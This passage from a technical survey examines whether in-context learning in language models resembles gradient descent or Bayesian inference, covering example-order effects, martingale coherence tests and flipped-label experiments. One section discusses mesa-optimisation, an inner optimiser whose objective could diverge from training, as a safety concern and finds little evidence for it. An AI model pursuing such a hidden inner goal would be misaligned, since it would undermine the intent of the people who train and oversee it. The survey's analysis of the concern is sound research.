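Another test used checkpoints of the language model GPT-J, saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The key, query and value matrices kept changing, while the model's accuracy with eight examples hardly changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning doesn't depend on one particular setting of the weights. But the gradient-descent construction doesn't depend on one setting either, because doubling the key matrix and halving the query matrix leaves every dot product between keys and queries the same. The average size of the weight changes therefore doesn't show whether the computation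 changed.

### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues argue mainly from the order of the examples in a prompt. If prompting were equivalent to some learning algorithm, reordering the examples would change the output of both by the same amount. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight AG News examples in 10 random orders and added up how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied. The model's output depended on the order, which is also a problem for Bayesian accounts that treat order as uninformative.

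This result rules out full-batch gradient descent as an exact description, but not online gradient descent, which takes a step on one example at a time. Deutch and colleagues make this point in reply, and note that the fine-tuning in Dai and colleagues' comparison was already sequential. Causal attention, in which no token has access to later ones, is also a structural reason to expect language models to resemble online descent. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* analyzes how causal attention affects a stack of linear attention layers with the gradient-descent weights.

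With full attention among the examples, all positions share one implicit model, and its weights approach the least squares solution as the number of layers grows. With causal attention, every position j has its own weights wⱼ, based only on the first j examples. As layers are added, the residual at each position shrinks to zero, so wⱼ ends up fitting example j exactly:

wⱼ = wⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ − wⱼ₋₁ · xⱼ) xⱼ / ‖xⱼ‖².

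This is one online gradient step per example, with a learning rate of 1/‖xⱼ‖². On the small prompt, the first example gives w = 2 and the second changes it to 1.5, so the prediction at x = 3 is 4.5. If the order is reversed, w ends at 2 and the prediction is 6. Full attention gives 4.8 in either order. The last example has too much influence under causal attention, and adding more examples may not fix this, because the steps don't get smaller as the prompt gets longer.

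The order of the examples matters only when there is more than one layer. In the first layer, the query uses the original outputs of all the examples, but from the second layer on, it uses residuals that the causal restriction has already distorted.

In the same work, models with full attention over the examples did better than causal ones on both real and artificial tasks. This fits the theory, but full attention lets each example draw on all the others, which could help under many accounts of in-context learning.

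Shen and colleagues anticipated the reply about online descent and also fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, and with Adam, a common variant that adapts its step sizes. Prompting was still more sensitive to order than either method, including in tests on two other language models. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, measuring the effect of order every 20 passes, and it shrank as training went on, whereas Dai and colleagues' version of the claim involves a single pass. The size of the effect is also a crude test, because online descent also predicts its direction. On the small prompt, for instance, the prediction should move towards the slope of whichever example comes last.

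A direct comparison of outputs gives better evidence against the strong correspondence. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from four tasks and compared the fine-tuned model's ten most probable tokens with those of the prompted model. On AG News with four examples, two prompts with the same examples in different orders produced more similar outputs than prompting and fine-tuning did. With eight examples, fine-tuning was also only 42% accurate on AG News and 49% on SST-2, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. They suggest that fine-tuning overfits small sets of examples, while prompting lets the model recognise a task it already knows.

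They also tried to test the weaker claim about an implicit model by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer. The outputs again differed from those of prompting. However, the implicit model in the regression networks exists only in the activations, so updating a stored matrix may not correspond to updating that model. The experiment is much stronger evidence against implicit fine-tuning of the language model than against gradient descent on a small model inside the forward pass.

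### An exact weight change for each query

*Learning without training* removes the need to approximate softmax attention by linear attention. It looks at the feed-forward network that follows an attention layer and multiplies the attention output by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the query without the examples, and a + δ the output with them. The goal is a changed matrix that has the same effect on a as W has on a + δ. The smallest such change is

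ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Suppose W is the identity matrix, a is (1, 0), and the examples change the attention output to (1, 2). Then δ is (0, 2), and ΔW is [0 0; 2 0]. Multiplying (1, 0) by the changed matrix gives (1, 2), as required. ΔW always has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, removing the examples and applying the corresponding changes at every layer gave the same outputs to about six decimal places.

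The numerical match confirms the algebra, but like the identity in Dai and colleagues' paper, it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It holds for random weights, for prompts without a task, and when a recurrent network replaces attention. The formula also requires δ, so it can describe the effect of the examples only after the network has processed them.

A better test is whether the weight changes resemble those of real training. On linear regression, *Learning without training* compares them with fine-tuning of the feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both reduced the error similarly as examples were added, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. Repeating the comparison in an untrained network, as Deutch and colleagues did for language models, would help show how much of this similarity comes from the network's training.

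The weight change also differs for each query, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all queries. For a single-layer transformer trained on regression, the researchers combined the separate changes for up to 100 queries into one fixed change. With enough queries, the fixed change worked almost as well on new queries. Regression is a favourable case because one set of slopes gives the right answer for every query, and a language prompt may not have such a summary.

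Chlon and Huang compared how well prompting and fine-tuning predict new data, measured in bits. An advantage of one bit means that the model gave the correct outcome twice the probability. One experiment used a three-layer transformer trained on regression with 8 input variables. When all the examples fitted in the prompt, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse, and prompting was better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per block of 16 test examples. In GPT-2, however, after four passages of Shakespeare, fine-tuning predicted new passages better than prompting did, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. These experiments did not limit fine-tuning to a single matched step, so they don't test Dai and colleagues' exact claim. But they show that the two methods can differ greatly in how well they use the same data, and that neither is consistently better.

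### Whether to call it mesa-optimisation

AI safety researchers are interested in this debate because of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a network that itself runs an optimiser. One concern is that this inner optimiser might have a different objective from the one engineers used in training. If language models performed gradient descent on their prompts, they would contain an inner optimiser that nobody had designed.

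The regression networks are literally optimisers in the sense that their layers can lower the loss on the prompt examples step by step, and training alone can produce such layers. But this definition would be very broad. The average of a list of numbers minimises the total squared distance to them, so any circuit that computes an average would also count. A linear attention layer similarly applies a fixed formula, without comparing possible solutions or checking whether the loss went down. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate doesn't check either, so whether one layer counts as an optimiser is partly a matter of definition.

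The safety concern depends more on what the inner objective is than on whether the term applies. In the regression networks, the inner objective is squared error on the prompt examples, and minimizing it helps the network predict the query's output, as it was trained to do. These networks therefore give little reason to expect a goal that conflicts with the training objective.

For language models, it's unclear what the inner optimiser would optimise. In the prompt that ends with "Marie Curie was", fitting to the two examples can't supply the answer "Polish", which the model must already have stored. Gradient descent could still help identify the task, but a defender of this view would have to specify the implicit model, its inputs and its loss. The mathematical identity from Dai and colleagues specifies none of these. *Learning without training* doesn't either, and it states that the network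 never computes the weight changes the paper describes.

The experiments on pretrained models therefore provide little support for calling these models mesa-optimisers, although the experiments don't rule out a small implicit model. Finding one would require evidence from the activations. For example, an experimenter could look for residuals at the example tokens that shrink from layer to layer, change one, and check whether the prediction moves by the amount a gradient step implies.

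## Tests for Bayesian coherence in pretrained language models

The Bayesian account concerns a language model's outputs, so researchers can test it without examining the model's internals. Nobody knows what prior a model acquires from web text, so coherence tests check conditions that Bayesian predictions must satisfy under any prior.

### What all Bayesian coin predictions have in common

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely before the first flip. After 30 heads in 50 flips, the add-one rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 31/52, or about 60%.

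Now let the predictor generate the next flip itself, using this probability, and add the result to its data. If the flip is heads, the prediction rises to 32/53, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 31/53. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is

(31/52)(32/53) + (21/52)(31/53) = 31/52.

Each generated flip changes the prediction, but the average prediction over all possible flips stays at 31/52, however many flips the predictor generates. This is the martingale property. It holds for any prior over a fixed bias, because the predictor generated the flips itself and they carry no information about the real coin.

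Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give an example where Bayesian coherence matters. A drug company has results for half the patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the other half before deciding whether to stop early. If the model's average prediction drifts as simulated patients accumulate, the decision depends partly on evidence that doesn't exist. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucinations".

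Exchangeability is a stricter condition, which requires that the probability of a sequence of flips not depend on their order. With the uniform prior, for example, heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails-heads-heads has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor that meets this condition on infinite sequences makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias, even if nothing inside the predictor represents a bias.

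Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but a rule can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, a rule for predicting coin flips might move its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each new result. From 50%, heads moves it to 55% and tails to 45%, so the average stays at 50%, as the martingale property requires. But heads followed by tails gives 49.5%, while tails followed by heads gives 50.5%, so the prediction depends on the order of the results.

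Both conditions assume that order carries no information. A Bayesian who suspects somebody may swap the coin should give recent flips more weight and put the probability of heads closer to 50% for flips further in the future. The hidden-topic model of Xie and colleagues is not exactly exchangeable either. A failed test is therefore evidence against Bayesian inference about one fixed task, but not against every Bayesian model of text.

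### Three checks on language models

Falck and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by stating in the prompt that the data were independent draws from a single distribution. They used three kinds of data: coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and patient records written in words. Half the patients in the records had a fever, and 70% of those with a fever and 30% of those without had a disease. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. In the coin and number tasks, each model continued each dataset 200 times.

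The first check is whether the generated values have the same average in the first and second halves of a continuation. The second is whether each generated value is as closely related to values several steps later as to the next one. A model that tends to repeat its last flip could produce the right share of heads and pass the first check, but it would fail the second.

The third check measures uncertainty by how much the average varies between continuations. This spread should shrink as the prompt gets longer. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, the standard deviation of the coin's bias is 0.067 after 30 heads in 50 flips and 0.034 after 120 in 200, so four times the data roughly halves it.

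For each check, Falck and colleagues ran the same simulation with a Bayesian predictor to find the range of results that chance alone would produce. The choice of prior hardly affected this range. In one of the coin tests, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours tails changed it by only about 0.0001. The table summarises the first two checks.

| Data | Continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
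| Coin flips | Half as long as the prompt | Mostly passed; GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 were the main exceptions |
| Coin flips | Twice as long as the prompt | More frequent failures |
| Normal numbers with mean −1 | Half as long as the prompt | All models tested clearly failed except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records | Half as long as the prompt | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

The failures on long continuations are hard to interpret. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations. When they made continuations ten times as long as the prompt, the open models drifted steadily towards one side of the coin. The drift shows that errors build up, but each prediction could still be close to the Bayesian one.

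The failures on normal data are better evidence, because they occurred on short continuations. Even GPT-3.5, which passed the main test, generated numbers with a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the noise has variance 1 must predict a variance of at least 1, since uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. However, a number such as "−1.3" takes several tokens, so some of the failures may come from difficulty in producing numbers.

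On the third check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't match it. GPT-3.5 was also too certain after only a few flips. An unusual prior can't easily explain both of GPT-3.5's errors. A prior concentrated near the true bias would account for the early certainty, but it would also make a Bayesian's later uncertainty even smaller.

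The results cover only models from 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall, and they were the only ones with instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models less Bayesian. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few models. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

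Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian, which is right if "Bayesian" means exact Bayesian prediction. But networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, like those of Müller and colleagues, also break the martingale property slightly. *Position* (2025) reports that these networks' average uncertainty falls a little over the first few generated values and then settles. If even these networks fail an exact test, how far a language model departs from the martingale property is more informative than whether it departs at all.

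### When older flips count for less

A common departure from Bayesian coherence is forgetting evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had open models predict coin flips described in words. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Flips shown in the prompt influenced the predictions more than the stated bias did, and three were enough to improve the predictions considerably.

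They then gave the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time and the last 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. The standard Bayesian rule did not match the predictions well. A modified rule, which multiplies both counts by a number γ below 1 before adding each new flip, matched them almost perfectly in some cases. With γ = 0.9, a flip from ten steps back counts about 35% as much as the latest one, and all the flips together never count for more than ten.

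Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but the discount makes the predictions depend on the order of the observations. The martingale test would not detect the discount, because the modified rule keeps the average prediction constant for any γ. The third check would detect it, because uncertainty stops shrinking once the prompt is much longer than the rule's memory. The discount could therefore explain why uncertainty shrinks slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, although Gupta and colleagues fitted the rule to other models.

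The experiment doesn't show whether forgetting is a mistake, because the coin changed halfway through and a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also have discounted old flips. A better test would use a single coin throughout and state this in the prompt.

### The cost of depending on order

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues reply to Falck and colleagues. They accept that a model whose predictions depend on order can't be an exact Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data. But they argue that this departure from exact Bayesian prediction increases log loss, and that the increase is what matters for prediction.

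If outcomes follow the Bayesian probabilities b and a model predicts q, the model's extra log loss on the next outcome is KL(b ‖ q) on average. When the same examples can appear in any order, this extra loss splits into two parts:

average of KL(b ‖ q) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

Here q̄ is the model's average prediction over all the orders. The first part is the loss that remains after averaging, and J is the loss added by using a single order instead of averaging. J is never negative, and it is zero when every order gives the same prediction. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 60%, and a model predicts 60% for one order of the examples and 80% for the other. Its extra loss is 0 bits for the first order and 0.151 for the second, or 0.0755 on average. The averaged prediction of 70% has an extra loss of 0.0326 bits, so J is 0.0429.

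Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss after 256 observations for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their Bayesian reference adds half a count to each symbol instead of one, which makes little difference with so much data. The last column below, which is not from their paper, estimates how much the Bayesian predictor itself loses by not knowing the true probabilities, using a standard approximation, (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) for k symbols and n observations.

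| Data | Extra loss, 7B | Extra loss, 14B | Bayesian predictor's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits | 0.008 bits |

The models' extra losses are small in absolute terms, but after 256 observations a Bayesian's would be much smaller. On two symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's total loss from imperfect knowledge is about 0.023 bits, roughly what a Bayesian would incur after 32 flips. For the larger model, the equivalent is about 52 flips. Both models use the evidence, but much less efficiently than a Bayesian would.

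The scores also reflect an adjustment to the models' predictions. Chlon and colleagues mixed each prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution over the symbols. Mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the loss, but it can remove far more when a model assigns almost no probability to the symbol that comes next. They describe the mixture as a safe version of the predictor and don't present its scores as the models' own.

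### Is the Bayesian rule the best description?

A small extra loss isn't enough to identify the Bayesian rule, because other rules make similar predictions. The obvious alternative is maximum likelihood, which gives each symbol a probability equal to its frequency so far. Chlon and colleagues compared both rules with the models' order-averaged predictions. With four symbols and one example, the models were closer to the Bayesian rule by 3.3 and 3.8 bits. With four examples the advantage was 0.76 and 0.86 bits, and by 256 examples it had almost disappeared, because the two rules then agree.

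The large advantage on short prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. After one example, maximum likelihood gives the other three symbols a probability of zero, or 0.25% each after the 1% mixing. Almost any cautious prediction is far from those values. A model that ignored the example and gave each symbol 25% would be about 4.3 bits closer to the Bayesian rule than to maximum likelihood, and would look more Bayesian than either Qwen model. The comparison rules out maximum likelihood on short prompts, but it doesn't show that the models update correctly.

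A regression experiment gives a more specific test. The models continued lists of digit pairs in which the second digit depended roughly linearly on the first. Least squares and the Bayesian rule give much the same best guess here, but the Bayesian rule also gives a higher variance for inputs far from the examples. The variance of the models' predictions correlated with the Bayesian variance, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.80. A model that was merely uncertain in general would not match this pattern. The predictions were still far from exact. The smaller model had an extra loss of 0.77 bits after 4 examples and 0.13 bits after 100.

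Chlon and colleagues also used simple probes to recover the number of flips and the number of heads almost perfectly from inside the 7-billion-parameter model. To test whether the model uses this information, they copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying random parts of the same size restored nothing. This is good evidence that activations carrying the counts drive the prediction. But maximum likelihood and the discounted rule also work from counts, so the experiment doesn't show which rule the model applies.

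Another intervention traced the effect of example order to the position numbers that mark each token's place in the input. Restarting the numbering at every example cut the variation in predictions between orders by a factor of about 21 and raised the log loss only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. The model therefore needs position information for some tasks, but the same information makes its predictions vary with the order of the examples when order is irrelevant.

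The benefit of averaging over several orders instead of using one also varies by task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. In question answering from several passages of evidence, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for a Qwen model and 0.010 for a Llama model. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that averaging over orders made predictions look more Bayesian. The reductions on MMLU and question answering don't show how close the averaged predictions are to Bayesian ones, because those tasks have no known posterior.

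The reply also doesn't answer part of the original objection. Log loss on real observations measures how well a model predicts the next observation, while Falck and colleagues tested what happens when a model conditions on its own output. A model could predict the next patient well and still have its predictions drift after simulating fifty patients. Aswadi and colleagues, whose method recovers a small transformer's prior from long continuations, say it is unknown whether the method works for large language models.

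### The same flips in a conversation

Agreement with Bayes' rule also depends on how an experimenter asks for the prediction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and asked them to predict the next flip each time. The models included both sizes of Qwen2.5 that Chlon and colleagues tested. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

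The overshooting may come from reading the question as a request to name the next flip. Someone who believes that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should name heads every time, so a model that reads the question this way would give heads a probability near 100% even if it had the bias right. Chlon and colleagues saw a similar effect of format. Their model followed the Bayesian probabilities when it continued a list of digits, but not when it answered yes or no to whether the next value would exceed a threshold.

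Samanta and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions follow from its own inferences. The models saw film ratings from one of four types of user, and had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not improve reliably. A Bayesian would predict the rating by averaging over the user types, weighted by their probability, so this gap is a form of incoherence that testing either task alone would not reveal.

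### Training the drift away

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a long list of answers to the same question and tracked the probability of each option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Adding a few of the model's own answers to the plain question to the prompt reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones reduced it more, and combining the two methods reduced it most. The fine-tuning used questions from one benchmark, but the drift also fell on two others.

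Less drift did not always mean better answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the model's plain answers were 78% correct. The distribution from a long list gave the right option only 50% of the time without answers in the prompt, but 78% of the time with five. Fine-tuning early predictions to match later ones therefore makes sense only if the later ones are good. Results for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, were also mixed. On one science benchmark, the average gap was 0.125 for plain answers. After fine-tuning, it was 0.194 with one answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five.

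The instructions also required the model to draw each answer independently of the earlier ones. A model that did so would not need to change its probabilities, so the test measures consistency more than learning. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same requirement to models that reason before answering. It measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian's starting belief would not predict the change, because only new evidence should move it. If a model regularly becomes more confident in the answer it first leaned towards, its reasoning is reinforcing its starting view.

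### What "approximately Bayesian" has to exclude

Coherence alone is too weak to define Bayesian learning, because some very different rules for predicting a coin pass most of the tests.

| Probability of heads | Average stays constant | Order is irrelevant | Uncertainty shrinks with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of heads so far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts with older flips discounted | Yes | No | Only up to a point |
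| Always 60% | Yes | Yes | No, because there is none |

The last rule never learns anything, but it is exactly Bayesian, with a prior that puts all its probability on one bias. The second rule is maximum likelihood, and after 50 mixed flips it is almost indistinguishable from the first. As with the regression transformers, the claim is testable only if its defender specifies in advance the prior and whether the order of the flips counts as information. Otherwise the defender can explain a model that learns too little by assuming a confident prior, or one that forgets by assuming a prior under which the coin's bias changes over time.

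The size of the permitted error matters just as much. If the limit were an extra loss of 0.05 bits per flip after 256 flips, both Qwen models would pass, but so would a Bayesian predictor that had seen only about 14 of the flips. If the limit were the full Bayesian predictor's own remaining loss, 0.003 bits, both models would fail. A useful limit lies between these. The test should also include short prompts, where the prior and the choice of rule make the most difference.

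On the evidence so far, "approximately Bayesian" is a fair description of how these Qwen models continue plain lists of symbols, if the phrase allows for a large loss of efficiency. The description doesn't extend to the long continuations that Falck and colleagues tested in older models, or to predictions a model gives in conversation.

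## How language models respond to wrong labels and accumulating examples

The coherence tests mostly used coin flips and lists of digits, for which the Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. Researchers have no such answer when a prompt asks for the sentiment of a film review, but they can still change the labels in the prompt examples and measure how the model's answers change.

### Random labels

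*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) made it easier to test the difference between recognising a known task and learning a new one. The paper defines task recognition as depending on the inputs and the set of labels but not on which label goes with which input, while task learning depends on that pairing.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced each example's label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, which removed the information about which label goes with which input. Each prompt contained 16 examples. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of those datasets. For nearly all models, random labels lowered performance by between 0 and 5 percentage points, with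 an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, worked about as badly as giving no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the mapping from inputs to labels.

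This conclusion goes further than the evidence. With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so random labels give no information about the mapping but don't contradict the usual one either. Some setups also did no better than guessing on many datasets, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The averages also hide some large effects, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

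### Flipped and meaningless labels

Labels that are always wrong are a harder test, because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative". They gave 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score about 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of the GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing.

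They also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy more in small models than in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the version with 540 billion did much better.

The evidence about size is weaker than Wei and colleagues suggest when they describe overriding the usual meaning of labels as an ability that emerges with scale. The size of text-davinci-002 is not public, and they count every GPT-3 model as small, including one with 175 billion parameters, because none reversed its answers. Training also affects whether models follow flipped labels. With such labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the accuracy of its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in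 language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels, none of them flipped, restored the ability to follow flipped ones.

Pan and colleagues compared random labels with arbitrary ones, such as numbers, on 16 datasets. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed as models grew or prompts got longer, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose in both cases. They infer that even small models recognise tasks but only large ones learn new mappings. They concede that a model might link the arbitrary labels to a concept it already has, which would make this learning an advanced form of recognition.

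### Longer prompts and finer measurements

Labels can affect a model without changing its accuracy, because the model can become less confident and still give the same answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probability of the correct label at every prompt length the models could take. For LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered the average log probability on all nine tasks. On the sentiment task SST-2 it fell by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying the correct label's probability by about 0.6. The effect grew with the number of examples, so an accuracy test with 16 examples would miss much of it.

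Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The prompt showed private messages between two of the researchers, and the model had to identify who wrote the next one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. This is good evidence that models can learn a mapping from labels, although they could still draw on general knowledge of how writing styles differ.

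With flipped labels, the models learned to follow the prompt to some extent, but they remained less certain than with the usual labels. This gap had stopped shrinking by the end of the longest prompts. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining, but a plateau within prompts of limited length is only moderate evidence that the limit is permanent. When the labels switched from normal to flipped halfway through a prompt, or the reverse, predictions favoured the more recent mapping, much like the discounting of old coin flips.

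Short prompts can make models look less able to learn reversed labels than they are. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight examples per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so it lost its usual mapping without adopting the reversed one. Eight examples are too few to support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that prompting cannot reverse labels in models of this size.

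### What the Bayesian account has to add

Suppose a Bayesian model considers two mappings, the usual one and its reverse, with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the usual one. Each mapping gives its own label a probability of 0.8. A correct label then multiplies the odds for the usual mapping by 4, and a wrong label divides them by 4. Random labels are correct and wrong equally often, so on average they leave the odds unchanged. Five wrong labels in a row make the reversed mapping more likely than the usual one. The same model can therefore keep the usual mapping after 16 random labels but switch to the reversed one after 16 flipped labels.

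This doesn't explain why random labels do more harm in longer prompts. Explaining that requires adding a third hypothesis to the model, that the labels are unrelated to the inputs. If half the labels are right, 16 examples favour this hypothesis over the usual mapping by a factor of 36, and 64 examples favour it by a factor of 1.6 million. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the hypothesis would have little effect at 16 examples and would dominate at 64.

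A Bayesian explanation of the effect of model size needs another assumption, because the ideal Bayesian answer depends on the training data, not the network. Smaller models may extract less evidence from each example. If a wrong label divided the odds by 1.2 instead of 4, reversing the mapping would take 38 examples, more than the 32 that Wei and colleagues used for two-class tasks.

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, cover recognition and learning with a single prior made of clusters of similar tasks. Examples change the weight of each cluster, which amounts to recognising a known task. They also move the centre of each cluster, which amounts to learning a new one. Take two equally likely clusters of slopes, centred on 1 and −1 and each with variance 0.04. Let the noise variance be 1, and let every example have input 1 and output 0.6. The expected slope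 then changes as follows:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected slope | 0 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The first few examples select the cluster around 1, and later ones pull the estimate towards 0.6. If the right answer is 1 and the outputs in the prompt are biased, the error falls with a few examples but rises with many. Lin and Lee found this pattern when they tested GPT-4 on a biased version of addition. Measured against ordinary addition, the model's error rate fell from 75% without examples to 34% with two, then rose to 85% with 16. Its error rate against the biased rule fell from 100% to 17%. They also found that error rates with random labels eventually rise in several language models, as their theory predicts.

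A single posterior can produce both behaviours even if the network computes them in different places. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one set of attention heads destroyed recognition of the task's labels, while removing another mainly reduced accuracy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining.

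### What the gradient-descent account has to add

The simplest construction, one gradient step from zero in a linear attention layer, does not match the results for either flipped or random labels. Its prediction is proportional to Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x), so reversing every label reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the model's size, but flipped labels did not reverse the small models' predictions. Random labels make the sum zero on average, which would leave accuracy near chance, but models of all sizes kept much of their accuracy.

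The account therefore needs an implicit model that starts from the usual mapping instead of from zero. Write 1 for a favourable review or a "positive" label and −1 for an unfavourable review or a "negative" label, so that the usual mapping is w = 1. One gradient step on the average squared error moves w to

(1 − η) + ηc,

where η is the learning rate and c is the average product of input and label. On average, c is 1 for correct labels, 0 for random ones and −1 for flipped ones.

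| Learning rate | w with random labels | w with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

With the lower learning rate, the model keeps its usual answers whether the labels are flipped or random, but is less confident in them. With the higher rate, flipped labels reverse its answers, and 16 random labels would also reverse them by chance in about one prompt in ten. If larger models behave as though they have a higher learning rate, this accounts for the main findings about model size.

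*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a theory of linear attention to give one reason why larger models might be more sensitive to labels. The theory limits the number of input directions that a single layer can use. The best small layer keeps only the directions in which inputs vary most, while a larger one also uses directions in which they vary less and picks up more of the noise in the labels. This explanation assumes that the number of directions can represent the size of a language model. The training tasks also average to zero, so the layer has no default mapping from inputs to labels to override. The theory therefore explains sensitivity to noise but not resistance to flipped labels.

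Experiments with flipped labels also test the claim that prompting amounts to fine-tuning the language model itself. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone does very poorly on flipped answers, while fine-tuning does much better. With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning does better partly because the fine-tuned model is closer to guessing. The comparison is still further evidence that the two methods use the same examples differently.

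### A formula for changing beliefs

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the Bayesian account to predict whole learning curves. They combined prompt examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In their formula, the log odds of a concept, such as a particular personality, are

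b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the prior log odds, N the number of examples and m the strength of the steering, while γ, α and a set how much effect the examples and the steering have. Examples add evidence, while steering shifts the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The logistic function turns the log odds into a probability, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as either the evidence or the steering increases.

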